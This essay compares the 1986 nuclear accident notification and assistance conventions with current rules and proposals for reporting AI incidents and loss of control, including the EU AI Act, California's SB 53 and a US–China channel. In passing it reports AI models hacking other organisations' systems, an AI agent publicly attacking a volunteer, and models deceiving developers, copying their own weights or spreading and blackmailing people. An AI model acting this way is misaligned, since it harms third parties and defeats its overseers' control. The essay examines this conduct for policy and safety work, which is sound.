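The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the convention's 17 short articles in full. Article 1 applies the convention to an accident at a facility, or in an activity, that belongs to a party or is under its jurisdiction or control. The accident must have released radioactive material or be likely to, and the material must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

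The same article lists the facilities and activities that count:

- any nuclear reactor, wherever it is
- any plant that makes or reprocesses nuclear fuel, or otherwise belongs to the fuel cycle
- any facility for managing radioactive waste
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste
- the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioactive materials for farming, industry, medicine and research
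- the use of radioactive materials to power objects in space

Sweden would have qualified for a warning in April 1986 under the Early Notification Convention, because the convention's trigger, unlike the practical trigger in the 1985 guidelines, does not depend on distance from the plant.

Article 2 sets out the main duty in two stages. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected, and say what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then "promptly" send them any information it has that would help limit the harm. Article 5 lists this information: the cause and likely course of the accident, the make-up, quantity and height of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring, and the protective measures taken or planned. The state has to send only what it knows at the time and must add to it later, so a short first message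 with many gaps is enough to comply.

Two features of these articles would matter between enemies. The duty is owed to any state that may be affected, even one that has not joined the convention, and the notifying state can send its message through the IAEA instead of contacting an enemy directly. Under Article 4, the agency must pass a notification on at once to all parties, all its own members and any other state that may be affected. It gives the more detailed information to parties and members that ask for it. A state may mark this information as confidential, which restricts what the recipients can do with it, but it cannot keep the accident secret from other governments once it has told the agency.

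Article 7 requires every party to name a contact point that is available at all times, and requires the IAEA to have one too. The agency's contact point is now its Incident and Emergency Centre, which works around the clock. Since 1989 the agency has published a manual on how to send and handle messages.

The drafters evidently did not expect every government to send a warning. Article 8 lets a state ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if that state has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention.

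### What the text leaves open

The convention sets no deadline in hours. "Forthwith" means without delay, but the convention does not specify the moment from which delay is measured. That could be when an operator at the plant sees an alarm, when a ministry hears of it, or when someone confirms the release. The 15- and 30-minute targets for shift supervisors come from IAEA guidance issued much later, and the convention does not refer to any such standard.

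It also does not define "radiological safety significance", so the state where the accident happens makes the first judgement. For this reason, Italy refused to join the consensus. Its expert objected that a state had to report an accident only if it concluded that the release would cross a border and be significant on the other side. He wanted states to have to notify unless the accident clearly would not affect anyone else. Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed a compromise, but some delegations argued that it went beyond the group's mandate.

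Italy had a strong argument. In the first hours nobody knows how large a release will be or where the wind will take it, and a government under pressure has a strong incentive to choose the optimistic estimate. The words "may" and "could" in Article 1 help somewhat, because a state doesn't have to be sure that harm will follow. A government acting in good faith would notify early under either version, but Italy's would have made it harder for one acting in bad faith to justify its silence.

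The convention provides for no inspections to check compliance, and it sets no penalty for reporting late or not at all. Article 11 allows a party to take a dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice if a year of talks fails. But it also lets states opt out, and Overheid.nl lists 37 parties that have done so at least in part. Of the eight nuclear-armed parties, only the United Kingdom has accepted the procedure. The United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan and Israel have opted out, as have Ukraine and Iran. Neither side can use the procedure if one of them has opted out, so Sweden, which has not, could not take Russia to court under this article. A judgment years later would not help anyone decide whether to keep cows indoors, but the prospect of one might have made officials more careful.

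The text does not mention war or define "accident". Wider rules of international law determine whether the word covers damage from an attack and whether the duty continues during hostilities. A state cannot escape the duty by leaving the convention on the day of an accident, because withdrawal takes effect a year after notice.

### Pledges and reservations

Because the convention does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, van Gorkom appealed to the five nuclear-weapon states of the time to say publicly that they would report them anyway. The British energy secretary announced on 24 September that the United Kingdom would in practice notify the IAEA and affected states of accidents to military facilities or equipment outside the Article 1 list. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a circular of states' declarations, records that Britain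 repeated this when it signed. Britain did so again when it ratified in 1990. China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) confirmed a similar promise in a diplomatic note in November 1986.

The American expert had told the drafting group that his government would, as national policy, voluntarily report all accidents that might have cross-border effects. The Soviet expert said that Article 3 created the conditions for his country to report accidents with weapons and nuclear explosions. France also made a declaration, according to Egypt and Sri Lanka. Both countries said when they joined the convention that they read it in light of the five powers' statements.

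India relied on the pledges most heavily. It called the convention defective because it treated nuclear-weapon states differently from others, and it ratified only "in view of the solemn assurances" of the five. It said it gave public declarations of state policy the same validity as other international commitments. This view has some legal support, because the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were binding. But China called its notifications voluntary, as did the American expert, and Britain described what it "would in practice" do. A court would probably hesitate to turn such wording into an obligation. The database lists no similar pledge from India, Pakistan or Israel, all of which now have nuclear weapons.

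Other states also said they were dissatisfied with the convention's scope. Mauritius regretted that it left out military activities involving nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia said that states should report all accidents, civil or military, even those with only domestic effects. Italy repeated its objection to the scope.

Iraq also declared in 1988 that its ratification did not imply "entering into any relationship" with Israel, and Saudi Arabia declared in 1989 that joining the two conventions would not lead to any involvement with Israel on the matters the conventions governed. Israel objected that these declarations were political and incompatible with the purpose of the conventions, and said it would treat both countries in the same way. If all three meant what they wrote, they had announced in peacetime that they might not warn an enemy of fallout. But they may only have wanted to avoid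 implying diplomatic recognition, and they could have warned each other without doing so by sending a notice through the IAEA.

### Three accidents

Article 1 covers every reactor, so a state must report a meltdown at a power station if the release could matter abroad. If the convention had been in force in April 1986, the Soviet Union would have had to notify other countries by the night of 26–27 April, when Moscow learned of the damage to the reactor. It would have had to do so earlier if what people at the plant could see counts as the state's knowledge. The television announcement on Monday, 28 April, would not have met the duty, because the Soviet government did not address it to any other state.

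Some meltdowns may not trigger the duty to notify. At Three Mile Island, part of the core melted but very little radioactive material escaped. A government in that position could decide that no significant release was likely to reach another country, and so comply with the text without notifying anyone. On the Italian view, it would have had to notify first and send reassurance later.

**A leak from a naval reactor in port.** Berthold Moser, a lawyer who wrote a commentary on both conventions for an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, concludes that the text covers all reactors, whether civil or military, fixed or mobile. India seems to have read it more narrowly, since it complained that the convention should have covered military vessels and aircraft. Moser's reading is better, because the words "any nuclear reactor wherever located" contain no exception for navies and the United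 States had supported covering reactors regardless of their use.

The threshold in Article 1 would still exclude most naval leaks. If a submarine spilled contaminated cooling water in its home harbour, far from any border, its government would not have to notify anyone unless the water could carry a significant amount of radioactive material abroad. The navy would make that judgement, and neighbouring states would have difficulty checking it.

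If the submarine were in a foreign port, the state that owns it would have to notify the host country. The owner might object that the leak began in the host's waters, so nothing had crossed a border. This would be a poor argument, because the convention exists to protect people in other countries, but no inspector could overrule it. If a fire spread from the reactor compartment to the submarine's nuclear missiles, the duty would cover radioactive material that escaped from the reactor but not from the warheads.

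In 1966 an American bomber broke up in the air over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off on the ground. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium spread over the surrounding farmland. The Early Notification Convention would not have required the United States to report the accident, because a bomb is not a reactor, a fuel plant or a waste store, and Article 1's entry for radioactive materials covers only those used in farming, industry, medicine and research.

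Under Article 3 the United States could choose to notify Spain, and its 1986 policy statement suggests that it would. The American argument that weapon accidents are a smaller hazard has some merit here, because most of the plutonium settles near the crash. But people nearby need a warning quickly, since plutonium is most dangerous when inhaled as dust. If the bomber belonged to a nuclear-armed state that had made no pledge, that warning would depend entirely on the state's goodwill.

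Anyone drafting a duty to report a loss of control over AI would face the same problem, because armed forces would probably want their own systems left out.

### Asking for help

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) does not oblige any state to ask for help or to give it. A state that needs help "may call for" it from other parties, directly or through the IAEA. It should say what kind of help it needs and, where practicable, provide enough information for others to judge whether they can meet the request. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. Parties also agree to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available.

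Under the convention, a country affected by fallout from an accident in another country can ask for radiation teams, medical treatment or temporary refuge abroad for its people, even if the government responsible admits nothing. If the convention had existed in April 1986, Poland or Sweden could have used it without waiting for Moscow.

The requesting state directs the assistance on its territory and must protect the people and equipment that arrive. The helpers' own leader supervises them directly, in cooperation with the local authorities. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time. Both sides must protect confidential information they obtain through the assistance and use it only for the assistance. The helpers must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before releasing information about the assistance to the public. These rules make it easier for a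 secretive government to let foreigners in, but they also mean that outsiders who have seen the damage may not be free to describe it.

The assisting state may offer its help free, and it should take into account the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If the help is not free, the requesting state reimburses the assisting state. Moser describes free help as the basic principle, but this seems too generous a reading of "may". When the United States signed, it declared that it would expect repayment unless it said otherwise.

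The convention gives foreign helpers immunity from arrest and legal proceedings for what they do as part of their duties, and exempts them from most taxes. If they injure someone or damage property in the requesting state, that state deals with the claims itself, except where an individual caused the harm through wilful misconduct. The requesting state must also compensate the assisting state for any deaths, injuries or lost equipment it suffers. States can opt out of these provisions. France and Ireland rejected both the immunities and the rules on claims, and China declared that the rules on claims would not apply to it in cases of gross negligence. The United States said it would treat any state that opted out in the same way. A government that sends a team at short notice must therefore check which protections apply in the country concerned.

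The Assistance Convention may be broader than the Early Notification Convention where weapons are concerned. It applies to any "nuclear accident or radiological emergency" and defines neither term. Moser points out that the second term, taken literally, would include damage from a nuclear weapon, even one used in war. Two points weigh against that reading. The IAEA's task is the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the Early Notification Convention leaves the reporting of weapon accidents to each state's discretion. Moser thought the question confused enough to need an amendment. The broad reading would do little harm, since the convention does not require anyone to provide help. After a crash like the one at Palomares, it would let the country where the bomb fell ask for help, even if no state had been obliged to notify it of the accident.

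### Too weak, or as strong as states would accept?

India, Italy, Saudi Arabia and Mauritius joined the conventions but put their complaints in writing. Moser called the treatment of weapons a regrettable omission. Austria's foreign minister accepted the two texts as a first step and wanted binding safety standards that IAEA specialists could verify. On this view, the duty to notify is weakest when a government is most tempted to hide something, because that government decides whether the duty applies.

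The usual defence is that a stronger text would have lost the states that mattered most. The IAEA's record of the final meeting supports this in the case of weapons. The United States opposed any reference to them until the day before the meeting ended, and then accepted only a sentence that imposed no obligation on it. France and China said that they favoured broader coverage, but they risked little by saying so while another delegation was blocking it. The opt-outs from Article 11 also support the defence. Nearly all the nuclear-armed parties used them to reject the courts, so some would probably have stayed out of a convention that did not allow opt-outs.

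The need to keep the nuclear-weapon states in the convention explains Article 3 better than it explains the lack of a deadline or the freedom states have to judge whether an accident is significant. A rule that states must send a first message within a few hours, or must notify whenever they are in doubt, would not have revealed how a weapon or a submarine works. Governments might still have resisted such a rule, since they dislike admitting to accidents that turn out to be minor.

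Sweden, which had the most reason to complain, was fairly satisfied. Its expert said the group had achieved more than anyone could have expected, and that states would be accepting binding obligations of a kind no multilateral treaty had contained before. He regarded the general terms as a foundation to which neighbouring countries could add bilateral or regional agreements with exact trigger levels, joint emergency planning and regular exchanges about smaller incidents. Article 9 encourages such agreements but does not require them, and countries hostile to each other are the least likely to make them.

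## Rules and proposals for reporting a loss of control over AI

No treaty obliges a government to tell other governments that an AI system on its territory has escaped control. The existing binding rules apply to companies, which must report certain incidents to a public authority. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, uses "incident reporting" to mean a formal notice to a designated government body. If nuclear law worked this way, the director of a damaged power station would have to notify the government, but the government would not have to tell other countries.

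The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for messages about AI incidents, but they have not promised to use it.

### What companies must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. Under Article 55, these developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention loss of control, so if a model copied itself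 onto foreign servers and did nothing else, its developer could argue that the Act required no report.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. A signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was responsible. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. As under the 1986 convention, the first report contains what is known at the time, and later reports add the rest.

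The five-day category comes closest to covering a loss of control. It expressly includes a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and it applies even if nobody has been hurt.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* notes that the EU deferred parts of the AI Act in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The duties on the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

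California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mentions loss of control by name. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
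- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a loss of control over a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that finds an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million.

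These deadlines are long by nuclear standards. Under IAEA guidance, a shift supervisor has 30 minutes to notify outside officials. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, unless lives are in imminent danger. For an incident discovered on the day the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the deadline would have been 11 May. Fifteen days may be reasonable for working out why a model deceived its developer, but it is far too long when a model is spreading through other people's computers.

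Neither law obliges the authority that receives a report to warn a foreign government. California's officials may pass reports to the federal government, and the AI Office must protect confidential business information. But the AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so an American developer that does so must report to the AI Office regardless of what the US government wants. Governments outside the EU get no such reports from American companies, and the United States would not learn of an incident in a Chinese laboratory through any of these rules.

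Both laws also leave out much of what armed forces do. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, both companies paused training of their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

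By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), citing Euronews. The Commission now plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of December, according to Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

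Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters had planned trials in mind, and the companies had meant to keep their models inside a test environment. It would be odd for a developer to lose the exemption by deliberately testing in public but keep it by doing so through carelessness. Still, the wording allows both readings, and the ambiguity matters because the period before release is when a model is most likely to do something its developer did not expect.

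If the Act does apply, the companies may still have reported on time. The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its incidents, and those months would not count toward the deadline. A drawback of this rule is that a company that reviews its records less carefully will have less to report. The 1986 convention has a similar gap, because it requires notification "forthwith" without saying when that period starts, but a reactor fire would not go unnoticed by operators for three months.

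### Would the triggers catch an incident?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out whether rules of this kind would catch the incidents they are meant for. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and the rules for other fields, including finance, public health and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order:

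1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this field, for example military use?
3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
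5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The criteria place each incident in one of three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents, most of them publicly documented, to see whether they would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the answer changed.

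The assessor classified five incidents as "escalate": a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude, the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two others were classified as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was clear. They were harder to apply to harms that build up from many small cases, which the assessor could escalate only by grouping them under the fourth criterion.

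The only incident that the researchers classed as loss of control produced an alert. An AI coding agent had its contribution to a software project rejected, researched the volunteer who had rejected it, and attacked him publicly. The result is defensible because the harm was limited. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so a duty to report would have been useless because no one knew who had to report. Nuclear accidents rarely pose this problem, because a reactor is at a known site.

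Gomez and colleagues' most important finding for a notification duty is that both the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require harm to have occurred before a company must report. A developer may see that its weights have been stolen or that a model has helped with a weapon, but it can't see any deaths that result, and the people who could count the victims don't know about the theft. The researchers argue that a rule should require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. A loss of control would often meet all three conditions.

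The paper identifies only one existing rule that requires a report before harm is confirmed, SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers. That count seems slightly too strict, because the Code of Practice also lists a model's copying of its own weights as a reportable breach. The paper's main point still holds for the AI statutes, which otherwise require reports only after confirmed harm. The Early Notification Convention, by contrast, covers likely releases as well as actual ones. Public health law goes further still, since the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a state to report a single case of smallpox, whether or not it spreads.

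Gomez and colleagues also applied the criteria to the Israeli armed forces' reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to select targets. The case fell under an exclusion at the second step, so an assessor would stop before considering how many people were harmed. They propose no military exclusion of their own and instead apply the exclusions that legislators have already written. Target selection isn't a loss of control, so the case doesn't directly test how the criteria treat one. But the step on exclusions comes before the step on loss of control, so a military system that had escaped its operators would be excluded too.

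Ten incidents are a small sample, and the same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged them. Other reviewers might have classified some of the incidents differently. But the gaps in the legal texts are visible without the test.

### The US–China channel

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Shortly before Xi Jinping's return visit in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

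The two governments published what they had agreed on 25 and 26 September. The White House wrote that they would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is almost the same but says "AI incidents", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the American term.

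What both governments left out probably matters more than their difference in vocabulary. Neither defined an incident, named the office that would run the line or set a deadline for a message. Bessent's proposal had included the word "notification" and a rough threshold, the effect on national security, but the published wording contained neither. The two governments agreed to establish a channel but did not agree to notify each other. Legally, this is much weaker than the 1986 convention, under which a state "shall" notify. It is closer to the contact points that Article 7 of the convention requires, without the rest of the treaty.

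The Chinese text deals separately with the armed forces, which are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also treats military crisis communication as a second strand of the talks. The separation may mean the AI channel is for civilian incidents, but neither government said so.

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews'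 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models and that the governments were still developing it.

If EconoTimes is right about the scope, this is the most useful detail so far. Governments would use a line for incidents with their own models to admit problems, whereas they could use a general line mainly to complain about each other.

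The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added little about the channel. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention an incident line. Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails, but he now agreed with Xi to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

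Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had already warned in June that support from the two leaders would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side had agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. That warning looks accurate so far. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need to be in the habit of talking before they have to use the line in an emergency. Two and a half months is not long to form that habit, and the 1986 convention didn't have a technical manual until 1989, though its drafters had at least settled what the messages should contain.

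### What researchers have proposed

Before the agreement, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggested a line for both civilian and military systems, modelled on Soviet–American agreements of 1963 and 1971. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that the weapon's actions are unintended. He also suggested that the two countries could notify each other of major training runs and new military AI systems, which would reveal far more than an accident report.

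The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has a more modest plan. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May summit, Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel that carries only technical facts. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would cover loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders, but not slow deterioration in a model's performance or attacks that one government has clearly attributed to the other.

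The proposal would put civilian agencies in charge of a US-China line because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute. The US agencies could be the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, and the Chinese ones could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Officials would use the line regularly for routine exchanges so that it would work in a crisis. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice of a call, which would be far too slow if an AI were spreading.

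Elmgren and Koh think that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to fear the same incidents, and they see signs that this is the case. Xi has called technological loss of control a concern, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has good domestic reporting yet, so each might have little to pass on, but they still favor starting now.

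After the September agreement, IAPS published a memo recommending a standard written template for messages about serious incidents. The template resembles the list of facts in Article 5 of the Early Notification Convention and would be an easy improvement. Having blanks to fill in makes it harder to send a statement as vague as the four sentences on Soviet television.

Another IAPS plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is broader. It proposes a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue would have military as well as civilian subgroups, and existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. That would close part of the gap that a purely civilian channel leaves. But the military part could be the first to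 stop when relations worsen, and the rest might stop too.

Chinese institutions have tended to prefer a wider forum. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, cites the nuclear convention as a model and recommends a global system centred on the United Nations. Two days after the September announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI but attached importance to the UN's central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service.

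A worldwide treaty would have one clear advantage over a bilateral line, because an escaped AI might harm countries other than China and the United States. The September agreement provides no channel for warning them. The IAPS researchers reply, reasonably, that two countries lead the field and can agree faster than 193. But AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which can pass one state's message on to all the others.

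The most demanding proposal relies least on honest reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and ban some kinds of research. It assumes that the parties do not trust each other, so the coalition would track AI chips and check what they are used for. A government that has to open its data centres can conceal less than one that only has to report by telephone. But the paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Checks on training also would not necessarily show that a model already in use had escaped.

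### The AI rules beside the 1986 convention

| | Early Notification Convention | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A release, actual or likely, that could matter for radiological safety abroad | Listed serious harms; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | "Incidents", undefined |
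| **Sender** | The state | The developer | The developer | Either government; office not named |
| **Recipient** | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | The other government |
| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
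| **Content** | Time, place and nature, then cause, release, weather and protective measures | Dates, harm, chain of events, model and response | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Not specified |
| **Military exclusion** | Nuclear weapons; military reactors are covered | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Lawful federal activity, in the definition of catastrophic risk | Not specified |

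The AI laws set more precise deadlines than the convention but require notifying far fewer parties. The last row matters most in wartime. The convention at least covers naval reactors, whereas the AI Act exempts any system used only for military purposes, however far the damage might spread.

If the defence ministry whose escaped hacking agent is breaking into foreign hospitals belongs to an EU country, the AI Act does not require it to report anything. SB 53 might oblige a Californian company to report if the agent ran on its model and someone died, but only to officials in California. American or Chinese officials could choose whether to use the new channel once it works. Under Elmgren and Koh's plan, the ministry could describe the incident as a malfunction with unintended effects abroad, which the channel would cover. But the government whose hospitals were failing might well call it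 an attack, and the plan would leave clearly attributed attacks to other channels.

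## Three views on whether a state at war would report

Suppose the country whose defence ministry has lost control of its hacking agent is at war, and the failing hospitals are the enemy's. One view is that the ministry would warn the enemy, because an AI that nobody controls threatens both countries. Another is that it would stay silent, because a warning would help the enemy fight. A third is that the government's promises matter little, and that it will report if it expects the enemy to find out anyway.

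Most of the relevant work is about rivals at peace, usually the United States and China, so applying its arguments to a war often means going further than the authors did.

### The case for reporting

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that a state that loses control of its AI in a race for superiority "jeopardizes the security of all states". They mean systems far more capable than today's, which could copy themselves to scattered data centres, steal money to fund larger projects and blackmail people who resisted. Two countries at war with each other might both fear such a system more than losing the war.

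They also point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and that it helped Russia secure uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. These precedents show that hostile governments can cooperate against a shared danger, but none of these governments was fighting the United States at the time.

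A state at war may also need its enemy's help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes containment as cutting an AI off from what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. If copies are running abroad, the home government has to either persuade other governments to act or violate their sovereignty. A contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the restrictions end. A state that cleaned only its own networks might therefore gain no more than a few weeks.

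War makes it easier to act without permission. A government already bombing the enemy's territory may be willing to destroy a data centre there without explaining why. That could work against copies of the AI in one known building, but it is a poor way to deal with copies on thousands of rented machines, many of them in neutral countries.

The enemy's restraint could matter as much as its help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack of unknown origin had struck vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and were spreading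 around the world.

The players said a Chinese attack would be an act of war requiring an assertive response, for example around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. A government that had lost control of an AI would therefore have a strong reason to say so, since the victim might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. This conclusion goes beyond the exercise, because the players were not at war with China and were deciding whom to blame, not whether to disclose an accident of their own.

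Elmgren and Koh also appeal to shared fears when they argue for a US–China incident channel. They note that Claude Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic limited, worried both officials in Washington and Chinese specialists. But they were writing about setting up a channel in peacetime.

In war, an agent built to break into the enemy's networks will probably do most of its damage there, so its owner has less to fear than the enemy if it escapes control. The case for reporting a loss of control is therefore much stronger for a general-purpose system that could harm anyone than for this kind of weapon.

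### The case for silence

The enemy would learn from a report that the system existed, roughly what it could do, and that its owner could not stop it. The enemy might also learn when to attack, because the owner may have taken some of its networks offline to search for copies of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues inadvertently provide another reason for secrecy. They expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if they fear the rival will use it to dominate them or lose control of it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might start by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with its training runs, and then openly attack the cooling or power systems of its data centres. It could also launch missile strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are unnecessary.

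The threat of sabotage is meant to deter reckless projects. But a government that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide any sign that its project is dangerous, and admitting that it had lost control would be the clearest sign. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that it would be rational for a state afraid of sabotage to spread false information to seem less advanced than it was. He was writing about hiding progress, but the same fear would encourage a government to hide an accident.

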